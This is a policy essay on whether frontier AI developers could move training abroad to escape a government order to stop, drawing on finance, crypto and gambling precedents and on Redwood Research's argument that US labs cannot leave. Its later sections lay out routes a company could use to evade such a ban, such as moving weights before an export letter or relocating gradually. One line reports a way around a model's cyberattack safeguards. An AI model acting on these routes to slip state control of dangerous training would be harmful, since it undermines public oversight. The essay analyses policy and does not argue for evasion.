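# Relocating frontier AI training: where comparisons with finance, crypto and gambling hold and where they fail

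## How businesses escape regulation by moving, and what an AI project would have to move

Most regulation applies only within a country's borders. Regulatory flight means moving all or part of a business to another country to escape a rule at home. Stockbrokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and betting firms have done this, though the states they left have sometimes regained power over them through their customers, payments or people. A company that trains the most capable AI systems may be able to move abroad in the same way.

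Suppose a government judges a new model too dangerous to build and orders such a company to stop training it. The company disagrees. Some months later the company, or a group of its engineers, sets up in a country that has no such rule (the host state) and starts again. Whether the order achieved anything depends on three separate questions: whether the project can leave, meaning assemble everything it needs abroad; whether the home state, which gave the order, can find it there; and whether the home state can stop it before the training is finished. The answers can differ. An exchange that advertises on the internet is easy to find but may still ignore every court order, while a secret project might give in at once if it were found. A state's reach here means its practical ability to find a project, bind it legally and make it stop or comply.

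### Three businesses that moved

In January 1984 Sweden began to tax share trading, charging the buyer and the seller 0.5 percent each, and in July 1986 it doubled both rates. The tax fell on the services of Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid it by using a broker elsewhere. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that large proportions of trading moved to London after the 1986 increase. The companies stayed in Sweden, and so did most of the Swedish investors. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) reports that these investors tended to trade less rather than trade abroad. Trading abroad was expensive for them because Sweden charged three times the combined tax on a purchase and sale when they moved funds out.

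Trading left Sweden, but how much left is less certain. Campbell and Froot have figures only from 1988, when Stockholm handled 61 percent of the turnover in the average large Swedish share. That figure fell to 52 percent by 1991 and was still only 56 percent in 1992, after the tax was gone, so either some of the foreign trading had other causes or it was slow to return. Tax payments by large American institutions are better evidence. These institutions paid 68 percent of the statutory tax on their Swedish trades in 1987 but only 13 percent in 1990, although the rate had not changed. Sweden never regained the ability to tax this trading. It halved the tax in January 1991 and abolished it that December. Barr and Sellin record in *Throwing sand in the gears* that turnover then rose dramatically.

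Britain taxed share trading through the same years and kept its tax. Stamp duty was charged on registering a share's new owner, and buyers of British shares needed that registration to get legal title, whether they were in New York or London. The same American institutions paid close to the full British rate. Investors could avoid the duty in some ways, such as by trading options instead of shares, but not just by going abroad.

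The Chinese case has gone through more rounds. In September 2017 regulators there banned the sale of new digital tokens to raise money and, according to the Law Library of Congress, barred crypto exchanges (platforms where customers buy and sell currencies such as bitcoin) from their main business. Within about three months the large exchanges were operating from abroad. Caixin's *Chinese Bitcoin Platforms Carry On* (2017) describes Huobi selling to Chinese customers through a platform in Singapore and OKCoin through a subsidiary in Belize. Huobi's customers could pay with the ordinary Chinese payment apps Alipay and WeChat Pay. The exchanges had moved their servers and legal addresses but kept the same customers and means of payment. Zou's *Running for cover* reports that some even kept their Chinese offices open and presented themselves as brokers or advisers.

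The fall in the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading overstates the effect of China's 2017 ban. The Law Library reports that the share fell from over 90 percent to under 1 percent, but Caixin put it at nearly a fifth when the platforms closed, so most of the fall came before the closure. Counting by currency also misses anyone who bought coins privately with yuan and then swapped them for other coins on a foreign platform.

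China tried again in September 2021, when the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* made it illegal for overseas exchanges to serve Chinese residents. It also made the exchanges' staff in China liable, along with anyone who knowingly helped them with payments, advertising or technical support. Huobi then announced that it would close every mainland account by the end of the year. "I have a family to take care of," said its founder, Li Lin. But TechCentral's *Binance did monthly transactions 'worth $90bn' in banned China market* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that users in China still traded $90 billion in a single month on Binance, a foreign exchange, which was about a fifth of its business. China had regained much of its control over firms with offices and staff in the country, but much less over the trading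 itself.

China's latest notice, issued in February 2026 to replace the 2021 one, bars Chinese entities, and offshore entities they control, from issuing virtual currencies abroad without approval. In *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*, Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a change of principle, with China's jurisdiction over token issues now depending on who controls the issuer, wherever the issuing takes place. The rule therefore now covers a Cayman Islands company controlled by a Chinese founder, at least on paper.

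British law let online betting firms avoid British licensing by moving abroad. Under rules in force from September 2007, a firm needed a British licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. Firms based in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar or four approved places (Antigua and Barbuda, the Isle of Man, Alderney and Tasmania) could advertise to the British public under their local licences. Firms therefore moved their servers and licences abroad while still serving gamblers in Britain. Foreign regulators oversaw most of the sites that British consumers used, according to the Gambling Commission's *Industry statistics*. The Commission, Britain's regulator, could not directly investigate complaints about those sites. It also sometimes failed to get information it wanted from the firms or their regulators, as the government complained when it published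 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* (2012).

Parliament responded by licensing gambling firms based on where their customers are. Since 1 November 2014, a firm anywhere in the world has needed a British licence if people in Great Britain use its site and it knows, or should know, that they do, according to the official notes to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014). Fieldfisher's *The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 commencement date delayed* reports that Gibraltar's operators went to court and won a one-month delay. A tax that also depended on the customer's location followed in December, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

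Of the three home states, Britain regained the most. In the year to March 2014, the online firms it licensed kept about £1.1 billion of their customers' stakes after paying out winnings. The Gambling Commission's *Latest industry statistics published April 2009 to March 2014* (2014) gives an estimate of £2.44 billion for the whole British online market at that time. The Commission put the online total for the year to March 2025 at £7.8 billion. Much of that rise must be growth in gambling itself, and returns from licensed firms cannot show how many people still bet on unlicensed sites.

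### What made flight work

These cases suggest five conditions under which flight succeeds:

1. The asset is portable, so that the business can move what it needs quickly and cheaply.
2. Some other country is willing to host it.
3. The business can serve its customers from abroad.
4. The home state controls no scarce input, that is, nothing the business must have and cannot get elsewhere.
5. The home state can live with some leakage, the share of the activity that continues outside its reach.

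All three kinds of business were easy to move. A share trade is an instruction to a broker, and a crypto exchange or betting site is mostly software on servers. Bitcoin mining was harder to move because it needs physical machines, but much of it left China with its machines during 2021. Willing hosts were also easy to find, and not all of them were lawless. To join Britain's approved list, a government had to show that its gambling regulation was robust. London did not have to invite the Swedish share trade, because it already had a market and brokers.

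Home states fought back on the third and fourth conditions, but none of them brought the business home. Where a state regained reach, it used a chokepoint, something the business had left behind, could not do without and the state could cut off. Britain used its gamblers in 2014, and China used Chinese staff and payment services in 2021. British stamp duty had a chokepoint from the start in the share register, while the Swedish tax had none for a foreign investor with a foreign broker.

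The fifth condition concerns the state rather than the business, and determines how much regulatory reach is enough. Sweden lost revenue and brokerage business, Britain put up with weaker protection for its gamblers for seven years, and China took four years to close the gaps in its 2017 ban. Nobody had to fix these problems by a particular date, and a rule that eventually caught most of the activity was still worth having. A government that forbids a training run because it fears what the model could do may not be able to accept a rule that takes years to work or misses some training runs.

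The precedents also offer little evidence on one of the three questions, whether a home state can find the business. No home state had much trouble finding the large firms, because a firm that sells to the public has to let the public find it, but states did have trouble making those firms follow their rules. An AI project that sells nothing while it trains doesn't need to make itself known.

### What an AI project would have to move

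A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, a computer runs it on data or practice tasks, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. The result is a file that can be copied. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. It can be done with the weights and suitable computers, without repeating the training. Frontier training produces models at or near the highest capability yet achieved, and it takes very large amounts of computing.

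A runaway project could therefore mean one that runs an existing model abroad or one that trains better models there. Engineers who carry a finished set of weights abroad can run that model wherever they find enough computers, but they need much more than the weights to train a better one.

AI projects need AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. They also need buildings to house the chips and electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is fast for construction, but it would still be a long delay for a project trying to escape regulation, unless it could rent an existing site. Projects also need staff with the right know-how and capital to pay for everything. Eventually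 they need customers too, unless their backers are content with internal use, in which a developer keeps the model for its own purposes, such as research, and sells no access to it.

The table sets these parts against the first four conditions, as they appear before any closer look.

| Part of the project | Conditions it seems to meet | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Portable as freight; hosts want them | Home control: export may require a licence |
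| Buildings and power | Hosts may welcome the investment | Portability: the project must build or rent abroad |
| Staff and know-how | People can travel; hosts want them | Home control: staff may refuse to go, or face penalties at home |
| Weights | Portable as a file | Home control: the state may guard or license the file |
| Capital | Portable as money | Home control: investors and banks may be at home |
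| Customers | The project can serve them over the internet | Home control: the state can bar sales in its own market |

Much of the right-hand column depends on which state gives the order. The United States, where Nvidia and Google have their headquarters, can control more of these inputs than a small country that hosts one laboratory. The main legal tool is export control, which requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how go abroad or to foreign nationals.

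An AI project also does not have to move all its parts together. The Chinese exchanges moved their servers and left offices behind, and an AI developer could likewise keep its engineers at home and rent computers in another country. This would avoid most of the trouble of leaving, but its most valuable people would still be within reach of the home country's police. The Chinese exchanges were in roughly the same position when the 2021 notice made their local staff liable.

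The precedents are least reliable as a guide to what happens with customers. Britain's 2014 law worked because bookmakers had gone offshore to keep serving British gamblers, so losing those gamblers would have defeated the purpose of the move. An AI project that is funded by investors and uses its model only internally has no sales for the home state to block, at least until the money runs out.

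## The view that AI developers will leave as exchanges and betting firms did

One view is that strict AI rules will lead AI companies to move somewhere more lenient and carry on, as happened with Sweden's share tax and China's first ban on crypto exchanges. AI companies have used this argument against particular laws. The American company OpenAI, for example, begins the proposals in *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) with "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless."

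The strongest version of the argument is that a developer could train a model under a lenient country's law and still sell it to customers in a strict country. Rules on training usually apply only where the training happens, while a finished model can be sent anywhere over the internet. The strict country would still get the model, with any risks it carries, but would lose the investment, the researchers and any say over the training.

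### What the companies threatened

A company can leave a country by moving its headquarters, training its models elsewhere or withdrawing its products from sale. The best-known threat was to withdraw a product. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in London about the AI Act, then a draft EU law. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports his objection that the draft might put ChatGPT in a "high risk" category with extra safety requirements. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said. Europeans would have lost access to ChatGPT, but Altman did not mention moving training or OpenAI's headquarters, which were in San Francisco anyway.

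The threat lasted two days. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called it attempted "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Altman then tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (DailyAI). He had also told Reuters that the draft would be "over-regulating" but that he had heard the EU would pull it back (Quartz). The threat looks more like bargaining over a draft than a plan to leave.

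OpenAI's next warning came in August 2024, when it wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his bill on the safety of frontier models, while supporting federal regulation (OpenAI 2024). PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes the company's prediction that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI did not say that it would leave too. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" in its letter. To escape the bill, a company would have had to leave California and also stop doing business there. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

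The clearest statement about training came in the British copyright dispute. The government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, and OpenAI wanted a broader exception. OpenAI wrote in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), filed in February and published in April, that firms choose where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It said complex and expensive requirements would "give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". If Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries, developers would probably "deprioritize the market", which presumably means that British customers would get products later or not at all.

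OpenAI described its British research and engineering staff as small and warned that it would find it harder to expand there. It did not threaten to move its headquarters, or any training already under way in Britain. As an example of what favorable law could attract, it cited Stargate, its $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States, which it said American copyright exceptions had made possible. Britain stood to lose future investment, and the rule in question protected authors and artists rather than public safety.

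Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has made the most explicit statement about relocation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". Anthropic was warning about a shortage of electricity and wanted the government to help companies build at home. None of these four statements is a threat to move frontier training out of a company's home country because of a safety rule.

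### What happens after a company moves

The companies' warnings stop at the point of departure, but the state can then respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model the whole exchange as a game between a government and a company:

1. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, it normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, staff and information.
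2. The company complies, withdraws from the market or evades the rule. Evasion here means moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country.
3. If the company evades, the government either tolerates this or extends its rule to conduct abroad.

The company considers how the government is likely to respond, and has little reason to pay for a move if it expects the government to extend the rule to its new location. Google avoided European copyright law by scanning books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and then offering its book search in Europe. European law did not cover copying done in America. Lancieri and colleagues illustrate the government's response with a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Europe. After an American court held that Microsoft did not have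 to give them to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which makes US-based companies hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored.

The game can end in four ways: the government leaves the activity unregulated, companies comply, some comply while others evade, or companies withdraw from the market. Among the precedents, Sweden ended up with no tax, Britain with licensed betting firms, and China with a mix of compliance and evasion.

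How easily a company can leave depends on what it has to move. Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is expensive, and sometimes impossible, for a business that relies on large physical assets, since the state can seize them, and much cheaper for one that supplies something digital. Frontier AI developers fit both descriptions, because a model's weights are a file but producing them takes buildings full of computers. Lancieri and colleagues expected the shortage of AI chips to ease and good training data to become the main constraint. If they are right, training should become easier to move, although a plan to spend $500 billion on infrastructure suggests that computing will remain a large part of developers' needs.

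Lancieri and colleagues then consider how other governments would act. A company that moves brings jobs and exports, and the new host may relax its rules further to keep them. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and passed some of the costs on to the rest of the EU. Countries may respond by harmonizing their rules, accepting one another's differences or insisting on their own rules whatever the consequences. Sometimes companies adopt the strictest large market's rule everywhere. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation, so a company looking for a lenient host would probably find one.

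At present, the United States might well be the country that hosts relocating developers. In a ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to move operations there. This makes the threat of departure more credible against Britain or the EU than against the United States, since American developers would have to leave the country that others are expected to move to.

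The model gives the view less support than it first seems to. Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare, even among companies with digital products, partly because governments can extend their rules. The model is also a poor fit for a developer that moves abroad and sells nothing at home. Their definition of evasion requires a company to keep supplying its old customers, so this developer counts as having withdrawn. Most products do little harm in a country where nobody can buy them, but a dangerous AI system could harm people even where its developer has no customers.

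### Taxes that push computing elsewhere

A tax can give a developer the same reason to leave as a ban on training. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to "shop" for the lowest rates, including abroad. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centers' electricity use.

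How much leaks away depends on what the government taxes. Faivre and Cen compare three options.

| What the government taxes | Does the tax cover training? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services, for example per unit of text processed | No, mostly use of finished models | Develop and run models in-house |
| Purchases of data center computing | Yes | Build its own data centers |
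| Electricity and water at data centers | Yes | Move computing to a place with lower taxes |

A government can tax AI services according to where the customer is, as Britain taxes gambling, but such a tax leaves out most frontier training. A tax on electricity would cover training only within the country, much as Sweden's tax covered only trades made through Swedish brokers.

Whether a company leaves also depends on the size of the tax. OpenAI estimated in 2024 that a five-gigawatt data center could cost $100 billion, according to a report that Abiri cites. If such a site ran at full power all year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost about $440 million, or less than half a percent of the construction cost. No company would abandon a finished site over that, though it might build the next one elsewhere. Contracts can also discourage a company from leaving. Faivre and Cen describe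 an Ohio scheme under which large data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the electrical capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that left early might have to keep paying.

Some leakage also matters less for a policy meant to raise revenue than for a ban on dangerous training, because a government that loses a tenth of the computing loses only about a tenth of the revenue.

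### Reasons to stay

Abiri, a law professor, disputes the idea that regulation slows AI companies so much that a country must give it up to stay competitive. If complying is easy, companies also have little reason to pay for a move. Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator set up a scheme in which firms test new products under supervision, and it authorized those firms 40 percent faster than usual. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. In AI, China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. One assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once companies had standardized their paperwork.

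Some of this evidence is weak. The firms in the British scheme may have been better prepared than others, and faster drug reviews show that a regulator can improve its own procedures, not that drug companies would be slower without the reviews. Abiri also concedes that bad regulation slows companies down, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that any safety rule will drive developers away.

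Abiri's argument is strongest for rules that developers can satisfy and weakest for outright bans, such as an order to stop training. A company facing a six-month delay can weigh it against the cost of moving, so a quicker procedure makes staying more attractive. But a quicker procedure does not help a company that is forbidden to train its model at all, and such a ban would also give developers the most reason to leave.

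Another reason to stay is that some rules apply to sales, and a company can escape those only by giving up the market. The AI Act mostly works this way, since it can apply to a developer anywhere in the world whose system affects the EU market. Moving offices or computers would not have helped OpenAI, which is why Altman spoke of ceasing to operate. The Decoder (2023) commented that OpenAI had never planned to hand a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. A threat to withdraw also has little effect on a government that would rather do without the product. The Decoder reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that systems which could not meet basic requirements were not fit for the European market.

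Companies sometimes give up part of a market. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta both held back new AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation. They also point out that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer may therefore have a reason to train elsewhere and still sell in Europe, as Google did with its scanned books.

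### Whether any developer has moved its training

None of the episodes above is a clear case of a developer moving frontier training out of a country because of a safety rule there, and no such case seems to be publicly known elsewhere. The start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore, but it was known for AI agents built on other companies' models, not for frontier training.

Companies also build data centers abroad to get cheap power, raise money from local investors or get a site running sooner. OpenAI listed planning rules and energy costs alongside copyright when it told Britain how to attract developers, and Anthropic's warning was entirely about energy. Surveys of company founders also reflect mixed motives. Abiri cites one by the British industry group Tech Nation in which 43 percent of founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the group's evidence stressed shortages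 of capital and skilled staff. Calling a foreign data center regulatory flight requires some reason to think the company would have stayed at home without the rule. A company that adds a site abroad and keeps its old ones has not left, although having the foreign site may make leaving easier later.

The lack of a clear case of relocation is only weak evidence that developers would stay if a government banned frontier training. They have so far had little to gain by moving their training. The laws they complained about dealt with safety requirements, disclosure and copyright, and none ordered a company to stop training. California's bill never took effect, and most of the AI Act would still have applied to a company that moved but kept selling in Europe.

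## The view that a frontier developer cannot get out

Another explanation for the missing departures is that the largest developers could not leave even if they wanted to. The fullest case for this is Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, which the American AI safety organization published in 2026. It considers a company that wants to be free of American control altogether, whether because of political pressure or because of strict rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. The argument has four premises:

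1. The government would notice the company leaving.
2. The president could block the move without asking Congress.
3. The company could not stay competitive without its American assets.
4. The president and other officials would want to block the move.

If all four are true, threatening to leave is also a poor way to bargain over regulation, because the government knows the company can't leave.

### How the president could block a departure

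The first premise is the easiest to accept. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move and get a great deal of money and equipment across the border. Smugglers get AI chips past American controls, but often in batches of a few thousand, and Redwood Research thinks a frontier developer would need to move millions. The developer's chips sit in data centers that the government can watch. Cloud companies, banks and shippers that helped with an illegal move would also risk prosecution.

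Redwood Research relies on two legal tools for the second premise. One is the Export Administration Regulations, the main American export control rules, which the president can change without a vote in Congress. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them. The other is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, the law behind many American economic sanctions.

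To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. The president can then freeze property or forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. People who deliberately break such an order can go to prison.

The law does not fit an American company perfectly, because the company itself is not a foreign threat. The president would have to say that the threat is frontier AI falling outside American control. Redwood Research expects this to be enough, because the requirement of a foreign threat has been interpreted broadly in the past. The president could more easily identify a foreign interest, since a company can hardly set up abroad without a landlord, a bank and a power supplier there. The president could forbid the company's dealings with each of them, even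 if no chip left the United States. Redwood Research thinks the government could also stop the company from moving its funds and model weights.

Weights are the most doubtful item on that list. IEEPA does not let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one company has already argued in court that an AI model falls under this exemption. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the same exemption when they temporarily blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

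The Supreme Court set another limit in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Redwood Research argues in a footnote that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a departure is an outright restriction. That seems right, since the Act expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions and does not mention tariffs. Still, the ruling makes it less safe to assume that judges will accept every new use of the Act, and using it to stop an American company from leaving would probably be new.

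### The Pentagon dispute

A company might win in court and still be unable to leave, because an asset freeze takes effect long before judges finish reviewing it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how slow court review can be. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the company insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

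The Pentagon then applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. A federal judge in California blocked one version in March and ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

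More than eight months after the Pentagon applied the label, the courts had not finally settled whether it was lawful. Anthropic could keep doing business because it had many other customers. A company with frozen bank accounts and a half-finished move would be much worse off.

### Why Europe could not simply take Anthropic in

The dispute led some Europeans to suggest that Anthropic move to Europe. In early March, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this was impossible in the short term, although he wanted allied democracies to host more of the industry. He gave two reasons, which also support Redwood Research's third premise.

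The first obstacle is computing capacity. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at a single American project, with more capacity on the way from Google and from a separate $50 billion data center deal. The EU's public supercomputers had a total of roughly 57,000 AI chips. Planned European sites would come too late for a company that expected the next year or two to be decisive. The EU's proposed "gigafactories", for instance, would not operate before 2028.

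Leicht's comparison is rough because it sets one company's commercial supply against public machines, leaves out Europe's private data centers and treats different chips as equal. But those private data centers would do little to help a company escape American control, because American companies supply around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, according to The Recursive. It also reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing.

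Leicht's second obstacle is capital. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to list before OpenAI to attract the first wave of investors looking for an AI company. A move would have meant reassuring those investors and listing on a smaller exchange, probably after OpenAI. A company that has already listed no longer has this timing problem, but it still needs money. The Recursive puts private investment in AI in the United States at nearly ten times the EU's.

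Redwood Research adds that the American government could use sanctions to make even ordinary payments difficult for a company. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would risk losing that business if it served a sanctioned company. The government could also press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply the company.

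These are strong reasons to think a company that relocated would fall behind its American rivals, but they do not rule out dangerous training. Even if a company with a tenth of its former computing power were a poor investment, it might still be able to train a model that its home government had forbidden.

### Europe's offer and the June export order

Leicht also warned against making a public offer to Anthropic. The American government knew that the company could not realistically leave, so an offer would not give Anthropic more bargaining power. It would let officials portray the company as disloyal, and Anthropic would have to reject the idea publicly to avoid further punishment.

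Austria made a public proposal anyway. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. Anthropic considered this a minor problem. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

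Later that month the Austrian government published a letter asking the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to explore hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). The controls were the immediate reason for the offer, but on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed them, and the company restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

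The June order is better evidence for the second premise than anything Redwood Research cites. It needed no vote in Congress or public rulemaking, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, despite a legal basis that the Harvard Law Review essay calls "novel and uncertain". But obeying meant switching off a service, which a company can reverse in a day, so the order did not test what a company would do if the government told it to give up its main work for good.

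### Whether the government would want to keep its developers

Redwood Research bases its fourth premise on support for American leadership in AI under both recent presidents. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called AI dominance a "national security imperative". The Biden administration had issued a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, though the Trump administration later dropped it. Redwood Research does not think moving to a friendly country would help, because the United States has often pressured its allies. For example, it threatened them over chip exports to China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran.

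The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about selling AI chips abroad, which might suggest that it would also let a frontier developer leave. Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect a stricter response. Chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departure would send profits abroad. Sales also make other countries more dependent on American technology. And the government can stop chip sales later, but would find it hard to bring back a company that had left.

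The Pentagon dispute is more ambiguous evidence. Redwood Research and Leicht both infer that a government willing to punish Anthropic over contract terms would react even more harshly if the company tried to leave. Yet Rozenshtein quotes Hegseth boasting after the June order that the Pentagon had "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". A government can refuse to buy from a company and also refuse to let it leave, but refusing to buy does not show that officials valued having the company in the country.

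### Possible ways around the block

Model weights may be a gap, because American export rules do not list them as a controlled item. A Biden-era rule created a category for them in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration formally removed the category in November 2026. Moving a company's intellectual property would therefore normally become illegal only after the government had acted, so Redwood Research's claim that it "would be illegal" is too simple.

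The government could act very quickly, though. The June order was an "is informed" letter, by which the government tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, but thinks that weights fit export law better than anything else about a model. A letter about weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June order, but it would have to arrive before anyone sent the weights abroad.

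A company might instead move its headquarters to, say, France and keep renting American data centers, which would require no smuggled chips or new buildings. Existing law seems to allow this. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American computers over the internet, though in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. The new November rule on remote access applies mainly to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

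But the US government can still stop a company in this position from training, because the training runs on machines in the United States controlled by American cloud companies, which must follow government orders. Leicht expects that Washington would soon cut off an American subsidiary of a European Anthropic. Moving the headquarters could even make chips harder to get. The November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. A developer that gave up its American headquarters would lose that exemption.

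A more serious objection is that a developer could move gradually. Redwood Research's argument depends on the shock of a sudden departure provoking a quick and harsh response. A developer that rented one foreign data center this year, opened a research office the next and then raised money from foreign investors might never cause such a shock. Each step would look like normal business, and might in fact be normal business. Redwood Research answers that even a gradual departure would probably provoke the government, and that the company would still struggle to do without American banks and cloud providers.

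Leicht recommends a gradual expansion. He wants a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business to be in allied democracies, which could attract it with government contracts, pension fund money, lower taxes and looser copyright rules. He thinks Washington might accept this if the allies presented it as investment in American companies and consulted the government throughout. His plan and Redwood Research's argument can both be right, because a company can build a great deal abroad without leaving the United States. But if the government later ordered the company to stop training, it might already have working data centers, staff and weights in another country, and blocking American exports would not remove them. The government could still threaten the parent company and its executives at home.

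Redwood Research's argument also applies only to the United States. Few other countries could threaten a bank or a chip manufacturer on the other side of the world. If Britain or Canada ordered a developer to stop, the developer could still move to the United States.

### When the same government has ordered the developer to stop

Redwood Research lists regulation to prevent catastrophes as one reason a company might want to leave. But much of its evidence about political will comes from officials who want American companies to build more powerful AI as fast as possible. A government that had banned a training run would have different aims, so the premises need to be rechecked for that case.

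The first two would hold at least as well as before. Officials who had just issued such an order would presumably be watching the company, and the president would have the same powers. The president might even find it easier to declare an emergency, since the government would already have said publicly that the model was dangerous.

The third premise would be much weaker under a training ban. Redwood Research argues that a company would lose its competitive position by leaving. That matters to a company that can keep working at home, but a developer under a ban has already lost most of that position. If the ban applied to every American developer, one that left would need only enough computing power to start training again, not as much as its rivals used to have, and its only competitors might be foreign. American sanctions would still make the move expensive, and the company would need investors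 willing to defy the United States.

Political will could strengthen or weaken. A government that feared the model would have a stronger reason to stop the project abroad than one that only wanted to keep jobs and profits, because moving the project would not remove the danger. But some of the officials and members of Congress who would fight to keep a valuable company might oppose the ban and have little interest in enforcing it overseas. A government that had acted mainly to calm voters might be content for the project to continue in another country.

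Many companies would probably prefer to wait out a ban. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic spent that time negotiating with the government. A company that expects officials, judges or the next president to lift a ban has good reason to keep its staff and chips where they are. That reason disappears if the ban looks permanent, and investors may then stop paying for idle data centers.

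At that point the company might break up rather than move. Redwood Research concedes that its measures would probably not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but it doubts that they could compete from memory alone with the American companies they had left. After a general ban, though, those companies would no longer be training new models, so a small group abroad would have more time to catch up.

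## The view that a project that gets out is harder to reach

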